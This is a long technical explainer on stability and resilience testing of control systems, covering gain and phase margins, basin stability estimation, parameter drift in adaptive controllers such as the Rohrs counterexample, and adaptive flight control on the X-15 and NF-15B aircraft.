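The hypothetical autopilot with $k=0.5$ per second has a gain of $0.5/\omega$ at frequency $\omega$ and a phase of $-90^\circ$ at every frequency. Its phase margin is therefore 90°, measured at 0.5 radians per second, where its gain is 1. At that frequency, 90° corresponds to a delay of about 3.1 seconds, so the autopilot stays stable if its corrections are late by less than that. Its gain margin is infinite because the phase never reaches $-180^\circ$, though a real aeroplane has further lags that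 would make it finite. These margins are excellent by ordinary standards, but the fixed autopilot still fails when the ailerons are reversed, because reversal shifts the phase by 180°, twice what the loop can tolerate.

The engineering software company MathWorks suggests in its documentation that a gain margin of 3 or more with a phase margin of 30° to 60° is usually a reasonable compromise between speed and stability. In one MathWorks example, a loop starts with a phase margin of about 45° and a gain margin of about 9 decibels, a factor of 2.7. Doubling the gain leaves the loop stable, but the phase margin falls to 8.6° and the gain can rise by only another 37% before the loop becomes unstable. The loop's response to a sudden change initially overshot by about 20%, but with the doubled gain it oscillates for a long time.

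This test needs no model, only the measured frequency response, as Lund University (2018) points out in a lecture on amplifiers. The two margins consider gain and phase separately, but Lessard warns in *stability margins* that gain and phase often change together. The shortest distance from the curve to $-1$ is a safer measure. In machines with several interacting loops, simultaneous changes much smaller than the separate margins can cause instability. The test uses small waves, so it measures behaviour only near one operating condition and can't detect a threshold further away.

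### Fast recovery and large disturbances

The speed of return is easy to calculate near an equilibrium. In the worked example, substituting $x = 1+y$, with $y$ small, gives approximately $dy/dt = -0.8y$, so deviations from the working state shrink at a rate of 0.8, as $e^{-0.8t}$. Near $x = 0$ the rate is 0.2, so the machine settles into shutdown more slowly than it returns to the working state.

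In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, the ecologist C. S. Holling (1973) distinguished "stability", the ability to return quickly and with little fluctuation after a disturbance, from "resilience", the ability to absorb change and persist. He argued that speed of return was the wrong thing to measure in many living systems. The spruce budworm, a caterpillar of Canadian forests, has low stability but high resilience. It is very rare for decades and then so abundant that it destroys the mature fir trees, but budworm and forest both persist. The fisheries of the Great Lakes showed the opposite pattern. They gave large, steady catches for a long time before the populations collapsed, and the fish did not return to their old numbers when fishing eased.

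Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, renamed the two properties. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance and speed of return near an equilibrium. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before it changes to a different way of working. Engineering resilience is a sufficient measure only if the system has a single stable state, because the system then always returns to it eventually. A machine with two or more stable states may recover quickly from every small disturbance but shut down after a slightly larger one.

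Holling claimed that holding a living system steady inevitably makes it less resilient. On African grassland, for example, ranchers replaced occasional heavy grazing with constant moderate grazing. This favoured productive grasses over drought-resistant ones, until a drought could turn the land to shrub. The mechanism is convincing for a community of competing species, but it doesn't apply to a thermostat, which loses no resilience by keeping a room at 20°. Whether it applies to a learning machine probably depends on whether the machine forgets what it no longer practises.

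In the worked example, the two sorts of resilience rise and fall together. The largest downward displacement the working state can survive is 0.8, the distance to the threshold, and its rate of return is also 0.8. If the threshold moves from 0.2 to 0.9, the working state stays at 1, but the rate of return and the survivable displacement both fall to 0.1. After a push of 0.01, the machine then takes more than 20 units of time to get within 0.001 of its working state, up from about 3. If the threshold reaches 1, the rate is zero and the working state is no longer stable.

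Critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, can warn of a tipping point, where a small change in a parameter destroys the stability of a state. A tester can give the machine the same small, safe push every week and time its recovery. Steadily longer recovery times suggest that the machine is getting closer to a tipping point.

The warning is not reliable, because nothing forces the two numbers to agree as they do in this equation. Menck and colleagues show this with a simple model of rainforest. Let $C$ be the fraction of land under trees, $r$ their growth rate and $m$ their death rate:

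$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \begin{cases} r(1-C)C - mC & \text{if } C > C_{\text{crit}},\\ -mC & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Below the critical cover $C_{\text{crit}}$ there are too few trees to keep up the rainfall they depend on, and the forest dies. With $r=1$ and $m=0.2$, a living forest settles at a cover of 0.8 and recovers from small losses at a rate of 0.8. Suppose a drier climate raises the critical cover from 0.2 to 0.7. The largest loss the forest can survive falls from 0.6 to 0.1, but its recovery rate stays at 0.8. The growth law near 0.8 has not changed, so testing the forest with small disturbances cannot show that the threshold has moved.

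Machines have thresholds like this too. The homeostat's relay closed at about 45°, and a tester could not find that angle by timing a magnet's return from 2°. An unchanged return time is therefore poor evidence of safety, though a slower return is a reason to investigate. A tester has to try larger disturbances to learn about the threshold.

### Basin stability and the number of trials

With many variables, there are too many directions for a tester to find the largest survivable disturbance in each. Menck and colleagues instead measure the share of random disturbances from which the system returns, and call this basin stability. If $\mu$ is the probability distribution of the states to which disturbances send the system, and $B$ is the region of attraction, then

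$$S_B = \mu(B).$$

*Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) explains that one can estimate basin stability by drawing $N$ starting states at random, running the system from each until it is clear whether it returns, and dividing the number of returns by $N$.

If the starting points in the worked example are drawn uniformly between $-0.5$ and 1.5, the 65% that lie above 0.2 return to the working state (a length of 1.3 out of 2). With the threshold at 0.9, the share falls to 30%. The figure depends heavily on the choice of disturbances. If the starting points run from 0.5 to 1.5, the original machine's basin stability is 100%, so the measure means little unless the tester also states the distribution.

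Menck and colleagues found that basin stability can reverse a ranking based on small disturbances. They simulated networks of 100 linked oscillators that were meant to stay in step. Networks with more random links did better in the standard analysis of small disturbances, but basin stability fell steeply as the links became more random. Real power grids and brains are partly regular and partly random, and the researchers conjecture that this structure is a compromise between the two kinds of stability.

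The sampling error is easy to calculate, because each trial either succeeds or fails. The standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{S_B(1-S_B)}{N}}.$$

If a machine recovers in 65 of 100 trials, the standard error of its estimated recovery rate is about 4.8 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 56% to 74%. A second machine that recovers in 70 of 100 trials is therefore not demonstrably better. With 500 trials, the standard error is below 2.3 points whatever the true rate. The standard error doesn't depend on the number of variables in the system, which makes the method practical for large systems, although each trial may take longer.

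When no trial fails, the formula gives an error of zero, which can't be right. Let $p$ be the true chance of failure. The chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is $(1-p)^{300}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. A tester who sees 300 successes can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, but can't rule out that the machine fails once in 150 trials. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The bound applies only to disturbances drawn the same way as those in the test.

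In some systems the regions of attraction are so intertwined that tiny errors change the outcome. Schultz and colleagues simulated a driven pendulum with four main long-term motions and rounded their calculations to different precisions. Some starting points then led to different motions, but the share of starting points leading to each motion, estimated from a sample of 1,000, mostly stayed within one standard error. The method failed for a mathematical map in which every part of one region has pieces of another arbitrarily close by, where the estimates varied by up to 50% depending on the precision. Schultz and colleagues suggest repeating the estimate at lower precision and checking that the change is smaller than the sampling error.

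Basin stability also counts every return as a success, however late or violent. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues, 2016) adapts the measure to account for what happens during the return, including how long it takes. If the machine in the worked example must be within 0.05 of its working state after 5 units of time, its score drops from 65% to about 48%, because it returns too slowly from starting points just above the threshold. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model for climate tipping* (2020) lists several other variants, such as survivability, that focus on desirable parts of the state space.

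### Measuring a single recovery

A tester often has a record of performance over time and wants to summarise it. Let $s(t)$ be the shortfall, meaning the baseline's performance at time $t$ minus the disturbed machine's. The disturbance starts at time 0 and the record ends at time $T$. Four numbers cover most purposes:

- Peak deviation is the largest value of $s(t)$.
- Recovery time is the time until $s(t)$ falls within a stated tolerance and stays there for a stated period.
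- Accumulated loss is the total shortfall, $\int_0^T s(t)\,dt$.
- Residual deficit is the shortfall that remains at the end, usually averaged over the last part of the record.

The two policies that each collect 80 points out of 100 both have an accumulated loss of 20 against a baseline of one point per step. The policy that drops to zero for 20 steps has a peak deviation of 1, a recovery time of 20 steps and no residual deficit. The policy that collects 0.8 points on every step has a peak deviation of only 0.2, but it never recovers and its residual deficit is 0.2. Which policy is better depends on the job, because a brief total failure may be fatal for an aircraft but trivial for a program that sorts documents.

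Recovery time is the easiest of the four measures to misreport. It depends on the tolerance, and some runs will not have recovered when the record ends. Averaging only the successful runs, as Capehart seems to have done, makes recovery look faster than it is. Reporting the share of runs that recovered by a fixed deadline is safer. The units can also vary with the task. For an AI agent doing household chores, recovery might be measured in extra actions instead of seconds.

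### Machines that keep learning

Lyapunov's definitions, the region of attraction and the rate of return all refer to a fixed equilibrium. Basin stability requires a fixed set of states to return to, which can be a repeating cycle instead of a single point. Gain and phase margins require the loop's settings to stay constant during the measurement. A machine that keeps learning changes its own settings, so the equilibrium may move or disappear during the test. A slow frequency sweep could measure the low frequencies with one set of controller settings and the high frequencies with another.

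One solution is to switch off learning and test a frozen copy. The results are valid for the copy, but they can't establish that the learning machine is stable, because a loop whose settings change quickly can be unstable even if every frozen version of it is stable.

Another approach is to count the settings as part of the state, as Ashby allowed, so that the definitions apply again. Usually, though, many combinations of settings work equally well, so the tester has to check whether the machine returns to the set of those combinations. Input-to-state stability can handle this because Sontag's theory extends to sets of states, such as repeating cycles, according to a lecture on the website of the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021). But if new data keep arriving, the settings may never stop changing, and there may be no such set.

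Measures of performance don't require the machine to return to any particular state. The robot that Santos and colleagues tested still approached the light after adapting to swapped sensors, but its neurons followed a new pattern. A tester who measured its distance from the light would find nothing wrong, while one who compared its neural activity would conclude that it had never recovered.

Ramirez, Restrepo and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Measures for Biological Adaptation and Resilience*, developed this idea for plants and other living systems. They score success in each state with a function, such as a plant's rate of photosynthesis, and track its average over many noisy runs as the surroundings change and the organism adapts. This method doesn't need a fixed point, but their calculations still assume that the system begins in statistical equilibrium, with steady averages, and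 that its response is roughly proportional to the change. A model in the middle of training would not begin in equilibrium.

Bennis proposes two requirements for wireless networks. After a violation, performance must become acceptable again within a set time, and it must then remain acceptable for a set period. Neither requirement assumes any kind of equilibrium, and a tester can check both directly from the record.

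Learning also complicates the choice of baseline. Suppose a machine scores 70 before a disturbance, drops to 50, and climbs to 75 by the end of the test. It has more than recovered its earlier score. But if an identical copy that kept learning without the disturbance reached 80, the disturbance lowered the machine's final score by 5 points. The undisturbed copy is the better baseline for measuring the effect of the disturbance, and testers can usually make one if the machine is software. A fixed performance standard matters more for deciding whether the machine is good enough to use.

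If one learning machine receives 300 pushes in a row, the later trials depend on what it learned from the earlier ones, and the 1% bound no longer holds. Restoring the same saved copy before each push and drawing the pushes independently makes the trials independent. The bound then applies to the machine as saved, before it has learned from any of the pushes.

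## When a lasting disturbance defeats an adaptive controller

An adaptive controller, which adjusts its own settings as it runs, can recover from every push a tester gives it and still fail under a small disturbance that never stops. The disturbance keeps changing the settings, and nothing brings them back. Control engineers argued over this weakness through the early 1980s, and it is now one of the better understood ways such machines fail.

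### How an adaptive controller adjusts itself

In model reference adaptive control, the designer chooses an equation for how the machine should respond to commands. As the machine runs, the controller computes this desired response, compares it with the actual output, and changes its own gains to reduce the difference.

Suppose the machine's output $y$ responds to the control signal $u$ as $dy/dt = -y + 2u$, and the designer wants it to follow a command $r$ as $dy_m/dt = -3y_m + 3r$. The controller uses $u = k_r r + k_y y$. A designer who knew the machine's equation would set $k_r = 1.5$ and $k_y = -1$, which makes the two responses identical. An adaptive controller starts from other values and corrects them using the error $e = y - y_m$:

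$$\frac{dk_r}{dt} = -e\,r, \qquad \frac{dk_y}{dt} = -e\,y.$$

Each gain changes in proportion to the error times the signal that the gain multiplies. If the output is too high while the command is positive, a smaller $k_r$ would have reduced the error, so the rule lowers $k_r$. If the command is zero, $k_r$ had no effect on the output, and the rule does not change it.

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several controllers of this kind are stable and that their error goes to zero. The proofs assumed that there were no disturbances and that the designer knew, roughly speaking, how many lags lay between the control signal and the output. But real machines pick up disturbances such as mains hum, and they always have some fast lags that the designer's model leaves out.

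### How a small disturbance ruins it

The trouble already appears in a controller with one gain, whose only job is to hold $x$ at zero against a disturbance $d$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u + d, \qquad u = -kx, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = x^2.$$

Here the error and the signal are both $x$, so their product is never negative, and $k$ can rise but not fall. This is harmless without a lasting disturbance, because $x^2 + k^2$ stays constant. If $k$ starts at 1 and a push moves $x$ to 1, $x$ returns to zero and $k$ settles at about 1.4, so a push test would not reveal a problem.

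If $d$ is constant, $x$ never reaches zero, because the controller needs some error to produce an opposing force. It hovers near $d/k$, so $k$ grows at a rate of about $d^2/k^2$, which gives

$$k \approx (3d^2t)^{1/3}.$$

The growth of $k$ slows but never stops. In these equations it even looks like an improvement, since a higher gain holds $x$ closer to zero. But if the loop also contains two lags of 0.1 time units each that the designer left out, it becomes unstable once $k$ passes 20. At 10 radians per second, each lag delays the signal by 45° and the machine itself delays it by 90°, for a total of half a cycle, and the loop's gain at that frequency is $k/20$. With $d = 1$, $k$ reaches 20 near $t = 2{,}667$, and with $d = 0.1$ it takes a hundred times as long.

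| Time ($d=1$) | Gain $k$ | Error $x$ | Gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.32 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 0.07 | 1.4 |
| 2,667 | 20 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The machine's error keeps shrinking until the machine fails. But if we count $k$ as part of the state, a bounded disturbance makes the state grow without bound, so the system is not input-to-state stable.

### The Rohrs counterexample

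Charles Rohrs studied a wide class of adaptive controllers in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), and concluded that none of them could be used with confidence. The best-known simulations come from a later report by Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), which also corrected errors in the earlier simulations.

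The machine in these simulations was

$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229},$$

where $s$ is engineers' shorthand for taking the rate of change. The first factor is the machine $dy/dt = -y + 2u$ from above, and the desired response was again $3/(s+3)$. The controller's design ignored the second factor, a pair of fast, heavily damped lags that most engineers would have thought harmless. The gains started at $k_y = -0.65$ and $k_r = 1.14$. If they are frozen, the loop stays stable until $k_y$ falls below about $-17$, so there seemed to be plenty of room.

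| Command | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 + 1.85\sin 16.1t$ | none | unstable within 20 time units |
| $0.3 + 2.0\sin 8t$ | none | stable for the 20 units simulated |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 16.1t$ | unstable within about 72 |
| 2.0 | $0.5\sin 8t$ | unstable within about 560 |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | unstable within about 1,120 |

At 16.1 radians per second the delay is half a cycle, so the loop becomes unstable once its gain is high enough, and the adaptation supplies that gain. The adaptation rule multiplies the error by the signal and accumulates the product, and the controller then multiplies the total by the signal. If the error is $a\sin\omega t$ and the signal contains $c\sin\omega t$, their product averages $ac/2$, so the total grows as $act/2$. The correction at that frequency grows with the total until the oscillation sustains itself. In the run where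 the command oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, this happened while the gains were still well within the range that would be stable if frozen, so testing a frozen copy would not have revealed the instability.

At 8 radians per second the delay is only 133°, and the oscillation does not reinforce itself. With the disturbance of $0.5\sin 8t$, the output appeared to settle into a small steady oscillation, but $k_y$ drifted until the loop would have been unstable even with its gains frozen. The constant disturbance also caused failure by making $k_y$ drift. With no command, the error equals the measured output, so $k_y$ falls at a rate equal to the square of the measured output, as in the one-gain example. Repeating the earlier calculation with these numbers puts $k_y$ at $-17$ near time 800. That fits the simulation, since an oscillation takes time to become visible after the loop goes unstable.

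With a constant command, Rohrs and colleagues found that every disturbance frequency they examined caused drift. The time to failure varied inversely with the square of the disturbance left in the output, so reducing the disturbance by filtering only delays the failure. They concluded that the existing methods were not a serious practical option. The journal version (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) has the same title but a milder conclusion, that adaptive control can be used where there is a safety net, such as a backup controller known to be stable.

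### Commands that carry too little information

In a commentary printed with the journal version, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström argued that infinite gain in the adaptation loop was not the whole explanation. A constant command can determine only one gain, but this controller adjusted two. In the example, every pair with $k_r = 0.5 - k_y$ makes the output settle exactly at a constant command. The starting gains lie close to this line, which also passes through $k_y = -17$ and $k_r = 17.5$, at the edge of instability. The command doesn't distinguish between these pairs, so a disturbance can easily push the gains along the line.

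Åström's remedy was a command that varies enough to determine both gains, such as a large enough low-frequency sine wave. Engineers call this persistent excitation. If nobody can choose the command, the controller can monitor how informative its signals are and, when they carry too little information, either add small test signals or stop adapting. Brian Anderson, another control theorist, linked the same lack of excitation to "bursting", in which the gains drift during a quiet period until the machine oscillates violently. The oscillation can supply the missing information, so the gains recover and the machine looks normal until the next burst.

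Rohrs and colleagues accepted that excitation helps but warned against treating it as a cure-all, since the disturbance it protects against may be extremely small. Frequency matters too. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, worked out which signals help when the gains change slowly. Let $H(i\omega)$ describe how a wave caused by wrong gains reaches the output error, and let $p_j$ be the power of the signals at frequency $\omega_j$. Roughly, adaptation is stable if

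$$\sum_j p_j\,\mathrm{Re}\,H(i\omega_j) > 0.$$

Power helps stability at frequencies that the loop delays by less than a quarter of a cycle and harms it at frequencies delayed by between a quarter and three quarters of a cycle. Drift can therefore occur without any disturbance, even when the commands are varied and adaptation is arbitrarily slow.

This makes the one stable run in the table less reassuring. At the starting gains, the boundary is about 4.1 radians per second, so a command at 8 is on the harmful side. The criterion doesn't prove that the run would have failed later, because adaptation in these simulations wasn't slow and the gains moved. But the run lasted only 20 time units, and other runs took 560 or more to fail.

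### What the repairs cost

Relying on varied commands means someone has to keep changing the machine's motion. The other standard repairs change the adjustment rule instead, and the one-gain example shows the drawback of each.

Leakage makes the gain decay unless errors keep renewing it. With $dk/dt = x^2 - 0.01k$ and $d = 1$, $k$ stops near 4.6, well below 20, and the error stays at about 0.22 instead of continuing to shrink. When the disturbance ends, $k$ decays towards zero, so the controller gradually loses what it learned. If the machine is unstable on its own, with $dx/dt = x + u$, leakage leaves an error of 0.1 even without a disturbance. Leakage also doesn't remove the danger completely, because a steady disturbance above about 9 still takes $k$ past 20. In a variant called e-modification, the leakage is proportional to the size of the error, so the gain stops decaying once the error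 is gone.

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small. If $k$ changes only when $|x|$ exceeds 0.2, $k$ stops at 5 for $d = 1$. But for $d = 5$, $k$ would have to reach 25, and the loop fails before it gets there. The designer must therefore know roughly how large the disturbances will be. Engineers have still used dead zones in flight.

Bounding the parameters with a method called projection is simpler still. A cap of 15 on $k$ keeps this loop stable under any steady disturbance. But it is difficult to choose a cap that is high enough for good control and low enough for safety, and the adaptive controller was meant to find such values itself.

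In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (2011), Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues reproduced the counterexample on a small unmanned aircraft. They added an artificial lag to its turning response and commanded an oscillating turn at 1.6 radians per second, the frequency at which the total delay was half a cycle. The standard adaptive controller's gains drifted, and its turn commands exceeded 100° per second. With e-modification, the aircraft stayed stable but did not follow even the constant part of the command. The researchers admit that better tuning might have helped.

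They also flew L1 adaptive control, which two of them had developed. An L1 controller very quickly estimates the combined effect of disturbances and modelling errors, but a filter limits it to cancelling the slowly changing part. Under the same command, it kept the aircraft stable and followed the command's constant part but not its oscillation, which was too fast for the filter. In another flight, they let the standard controller go unstable and then switched to L1, which restored stability in about 1.5 seconds. L1 trades fast tracking for predictable behaviour. It also needs limits set in advance, and when these were too tight for the turbulence, the controller oscillated for a few seconds.

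A recent repair keeps the adjustment rule unchanged but switches it off while the vibration is low. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, clamped a half-metre aluminium beam at one end, shook it at 20 cycles per second, and had an adaptive controller cancel the vibration with a second shaker. The controller quietened the beam but kept adjusting, and its performance got worse again. When they froze the gains whenever a running average of the vibration was below a threshold, the beam stayed quiet. Averaging suits vibration better than an ordinary dead zone because an oscillating error passes through zero twice in every cycle, even when the vibration is large. The evidence is one pair of runs in simulation and one on the beam, and there is no general proof. The controller must also be able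 to reach the threshold, or adaptation never stops.

### What current theory guarantees

The strongest recent guarantees don't require the designer to know the size of the disturbance. In *DADS Under Unknown Input Coefficients*, Karafyllis and Krstic (2025) combine a dead zone with a control force that rises more than proportionally with the error. They prove that, for any bounded disturbance, however large, the error ends up within a limit the designer chooses and the gain stops growing. For a machine with one variable, *Robust output stability and input-to-output stability based on output dissipation* (2025) gives the largest final error as $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a constant the designer sets.

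The proof by Karafyllis and Krstic requires that the designer know which way the control pushes and that the control act at the same point as the disturbance, so that it could in principle cancel the disturbance directly. Two overlooked lags break this second condition. In the one-gain example, holding the error to 0.01 against a disturbance of 1 takes a gain of at least 100, but the lags limit the gain to 20. The theorem rules out endless drift in the machine it describes, but a designer who has overlooked a lag can still specify more accuracy than the real machine can achieve.

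*Adaptive Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2026) deals with machines whose properties change over time. Its method uses a dead zone and bounded parameters. It does not need varied inputs, but someone has to supply the bounds.

### How a short test passes a failing machine

A tester who ran the one-gain controller for 100 time units would see a small, shrinking error and a healthy gain margin of 3. Dobrokhodov and colleagues saw the same thing in flight experiments. Before they added any artificial lag, the standard controller followed its commands satisfactorily in a recording of about a minute, while its gains slowly diverged.

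An adaptive controller can also recover from a disturbance the first time and fail when it is repeated. In a ground test with the flight hardware connected to a simulated aircraft, engineers added a lightly damped vibration like that of a bending airframe, then injected a strong oscillation at the same frequency into the sensor signal. The standard controller recovered in about ten seconds, and recovered again when they removed the oscillation a minute later. Twenty seconds after that, they injected the same oscillation again, and the gains drifted at once and the loop went unstable. Tracking had recovered after the first injection, but the gains had probably not returned to their earlier values.

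In another ground test they locked the left aileron at −6°. The standard adaptive controller regained full performance in about 20 seconds and held it for more than a minute. When they freed the aileron, the gains drifted and the aircraft became unstable, much as the homeostat did when Ashby removed the glass fibre. The ordinary autopilot, with no adaptive controller attached, had also recovered from the locked aileron in about 20 seconds. If they had ended the test at the recovery, they would have credited the adaptive controller with something the autopilot could do alone and missed the instability it added.

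Running every test for thousands of time units is often impractical. The time to failure varies with the inverse square of the disturbance, so a tester can shorten the wait by using a larger disturbance. With $d = 10$, the one-gain controller fails after about 27 time units instead of 2,667. This can mislead when the controller has a dead zone, since the version that stops at 5 is safe indefinitely at $d = 1$ but fails at $d = 5$. Recording the gains along with the error is safer. Between times 100 and 1,000 in the example, the error halves, which looks like progress, but the gain more than doubles without levelling off. If the gains are inaccessible, the tester can take quick measurements of the gain margin while the disturbance continues.

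## Adaptive aircraft and failures injected in flight

Engineers put an adaptive controller on a piloted aircraft, the X-15, well before theorists had explained parameter drift. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet (14 km), and it could climb as high as 354,200 feet (108 km) and fly at more than six times the speed of sound. Its tail surfaces had a strong effect in dense air and almost none at the top of the climb, so the best gain changed greatly during a flight. On two of the three X-15s, the pilot selected the gains. The third had Honeywell's MH-96 controller, which set the gains itself.

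### How the MH-96 set its gain

The MH-96 compared the plane's rotation rate with the rate the pilot had asked for, multiplied the difference by a gain, and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. The designers wanted the highest gain possible at every moment, right at the edge of oscillation. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that this kept the gain margin near zero at all times. Engineers normally require a much larger margin, but the controller was supposed to lower the gain as soon as an oscillation grew.

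A filter picked out oscillations at the frequency where the loop would first become unstable. If $A$ is the size of the filtered signal and $A_0$ a fixed reference, the gain $k$ changed roughly as

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = c\,(A_0 - A),$$

where $c$ sets the speed of adjustment. The gain rose while the loop was quiet and fell when it oscillated. If the plane descended into air that made its tail twice as effective, the loop would begin to oscillate at half the old gain, and $k$ should have settled there. The controller did not need to measure airspeed or air pressure. Its gain also had fixed upper and lower limits, so it could not drift indefinitely.

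Two kinds of signal made the system set the wrong gain. Turbulence, electrical noise and stick movements all contain some of the filter's frequency, so they made $A$ too large and lowered the gain unnecessarily. A large, slow signal drove the electronics to their limit, where a small oscillation on top of it no longer registered, and the gain kept rising until the loop was unstable.

### What earlier flights had shown

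The MH-96 adaptive control system flew 65 times on the X-15. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that the system's gain was not close to the intended value for most of the flight time, usually without the pilot noticing. In dense air, pilots rated the adaptive X-15 about the same as the other two X-15s. They preferred it above the atmosphere and during re-entry, when its higher gain damped oscillations before the air thickened.

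The ratings are similar partly because pilots make their own adjustments. They move the stick until the plane does what they want, so they barely noticed that the MH-96 kept the plane's response to the stick constant. The adaptation and the duplicate circuits also hid faults. Eight electronic components failed during the programme with no effect on performance, and only maintenance technicians found the failures.

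More seriously, the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights. The X-15 used the same pair of tail surfaces for pitch (nose up or down) and roll, and they could move no faster than 26° per second. On one of these flights, the pitch gain was far too high, and a modest command from the pilot started a pitch oscillation that used all the surfaces' available movement and left none for roll.

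In thin air the X-15 steered with small rocket thrusters. The MH-96 switched them on when its average gain reached the 90% level and off when it fell to 60%. This normally worked, because the gain was high where the air was thin. But simulator tests had also shown that a sharp movement of the stick could lower the gain enough to switch the thrusters off for a moment. Engineers reduced the effect of stick movements on the gain and changed the switching to allow for brief dips.

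### The accident of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was the pilot on the 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that one minute after release, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc, disturbing the plane's electrical system for almost three minutes. NASA had not required anyone to test such equipment under flight conditions before installing it.

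The noise repeatedly pushed the gains down, so the MH-96 kept the thrusters off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere. The simulator had shown the same weakness, but there the gains had dipped only briefly. Nothing in the cockpit showed Adams that the thrusters were off. By coincidence, they had just come back on each time he was due to manoeuvre, so the plane responded.

Meanwhile the plane's nose was drifting to the right. Near the top of the climb, Adams changed to a separate manual stick for the thrusters and turned the plane further the wrong way. He had set the main attitude instrument to the less common of its two modes, but seems to have read it as if it were in the usual one. At 240,000 feet the X-15 was flying sideways, and it entered a spin.

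The X-15 came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, after three turns. By then the large commands and fast rotation had masked the signal that normally lowered the gains, and all the gains had risen to their maximum, much too high for the denser air below. Seven seconds later the tail surfaces began swinging through 20° at their maximum rate, completing a cycle about every 1.5 seconds, which left the plane without effective control in pitch or roll. After another 17 seconds it broke up, and Adams died. As of 2014, this was the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014).

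The electrical fault started the accident, but the MH-96 made it much worse. Its response to electrical noise caused a loss of steering, whereas working thrusters would have resisted the turn. It then produced the oscillation that Barshi and colleagues think destroyed the plane. They think Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he changed to the manual stick, as the procedure required. Thompson and Welsh point out that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would also have prevented it. They still partly blame the adaptive feature, because it was supposed to work despite such limitations. This seems fair, particularly because the same instability had occurred on two earlier flights.

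The evidence that the pilot was disoriented is weaker. The accident board speculated that Adams was prone to spatial disorientation, a false sense of one's position and motion. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that it affected Adams during the powered climb or the experimental manoeuvres. Their finding doesn't cover the period of manual control, but a misread instrument and a very heavy workload could explain his errors then. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise stress how the electrical, control and instrument failures affected the pilot's decisions. Ground controllers had signs of trouble from the first minute but kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues think the plane would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted the mission.

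It is uncertain whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the plane. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with a reconstructed MH-96 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated plane drifted off its heading and crashed, but it completed the flight when given a newer controller with a stability proof. The simulation can't support their conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The real fault lowered the gains and switched off the thrusters, which the simulation did not include. In the simulation, a simple automatic controller also took the place of the pilot. The result is good evidence only that the newer controller can cope with a weakened tail surface.

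### A network that learned in the air

In 2006 NASA began testing a small neural network on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter, and this time engineers injected the failures deliberately. The plane's ordinary controller compared its motion with a reference model and corrected the difference. The network added a further correction, a weighted sum of signals such as the pitch rate error and the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. Eighty times a second it adjusted its weights by a rule of the form

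$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = -g\,\big(e\,b_i + \ell\,|e|\,w_i\big).$$

Here $e$ is an error signal, $b_i$ is the input that weight $w_i$ multiplies, and $g$ and $\ell$ set the rates of learning and leakage. The first term is the error times the input, as in the drifting controllers. The second term is the repair called e-modification. The designers also limited the weights and used dead zones, set at 120% of the errors they saw in simulated manoeuvres of a healthy plane.

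The first test used the canards, two small surfaces ahead of the wing that normally moved with the angle of attack to keep the plane from becoming too unstable. Engineers multiplied this response by a negative number, which reversed it and made the plane less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives the margins with and without the network. The gain margin here is how far the loop gain could fall, rather than rise, before the plane became unstable.

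| Canard multiplier | Phase margin, no adaptation | Phase margin, adaptation | Gain margin, no adaptation | Gain margin, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB |
| −1.75 | 12.4° | not flown | 0.6 dB | not flown |

Without adaptation at −1.75, a further 7% loss of gain would have made the plane unstable. The network restored most of the lost margin at every setting where the pilots flew with it, which did not yet include the most severe one.

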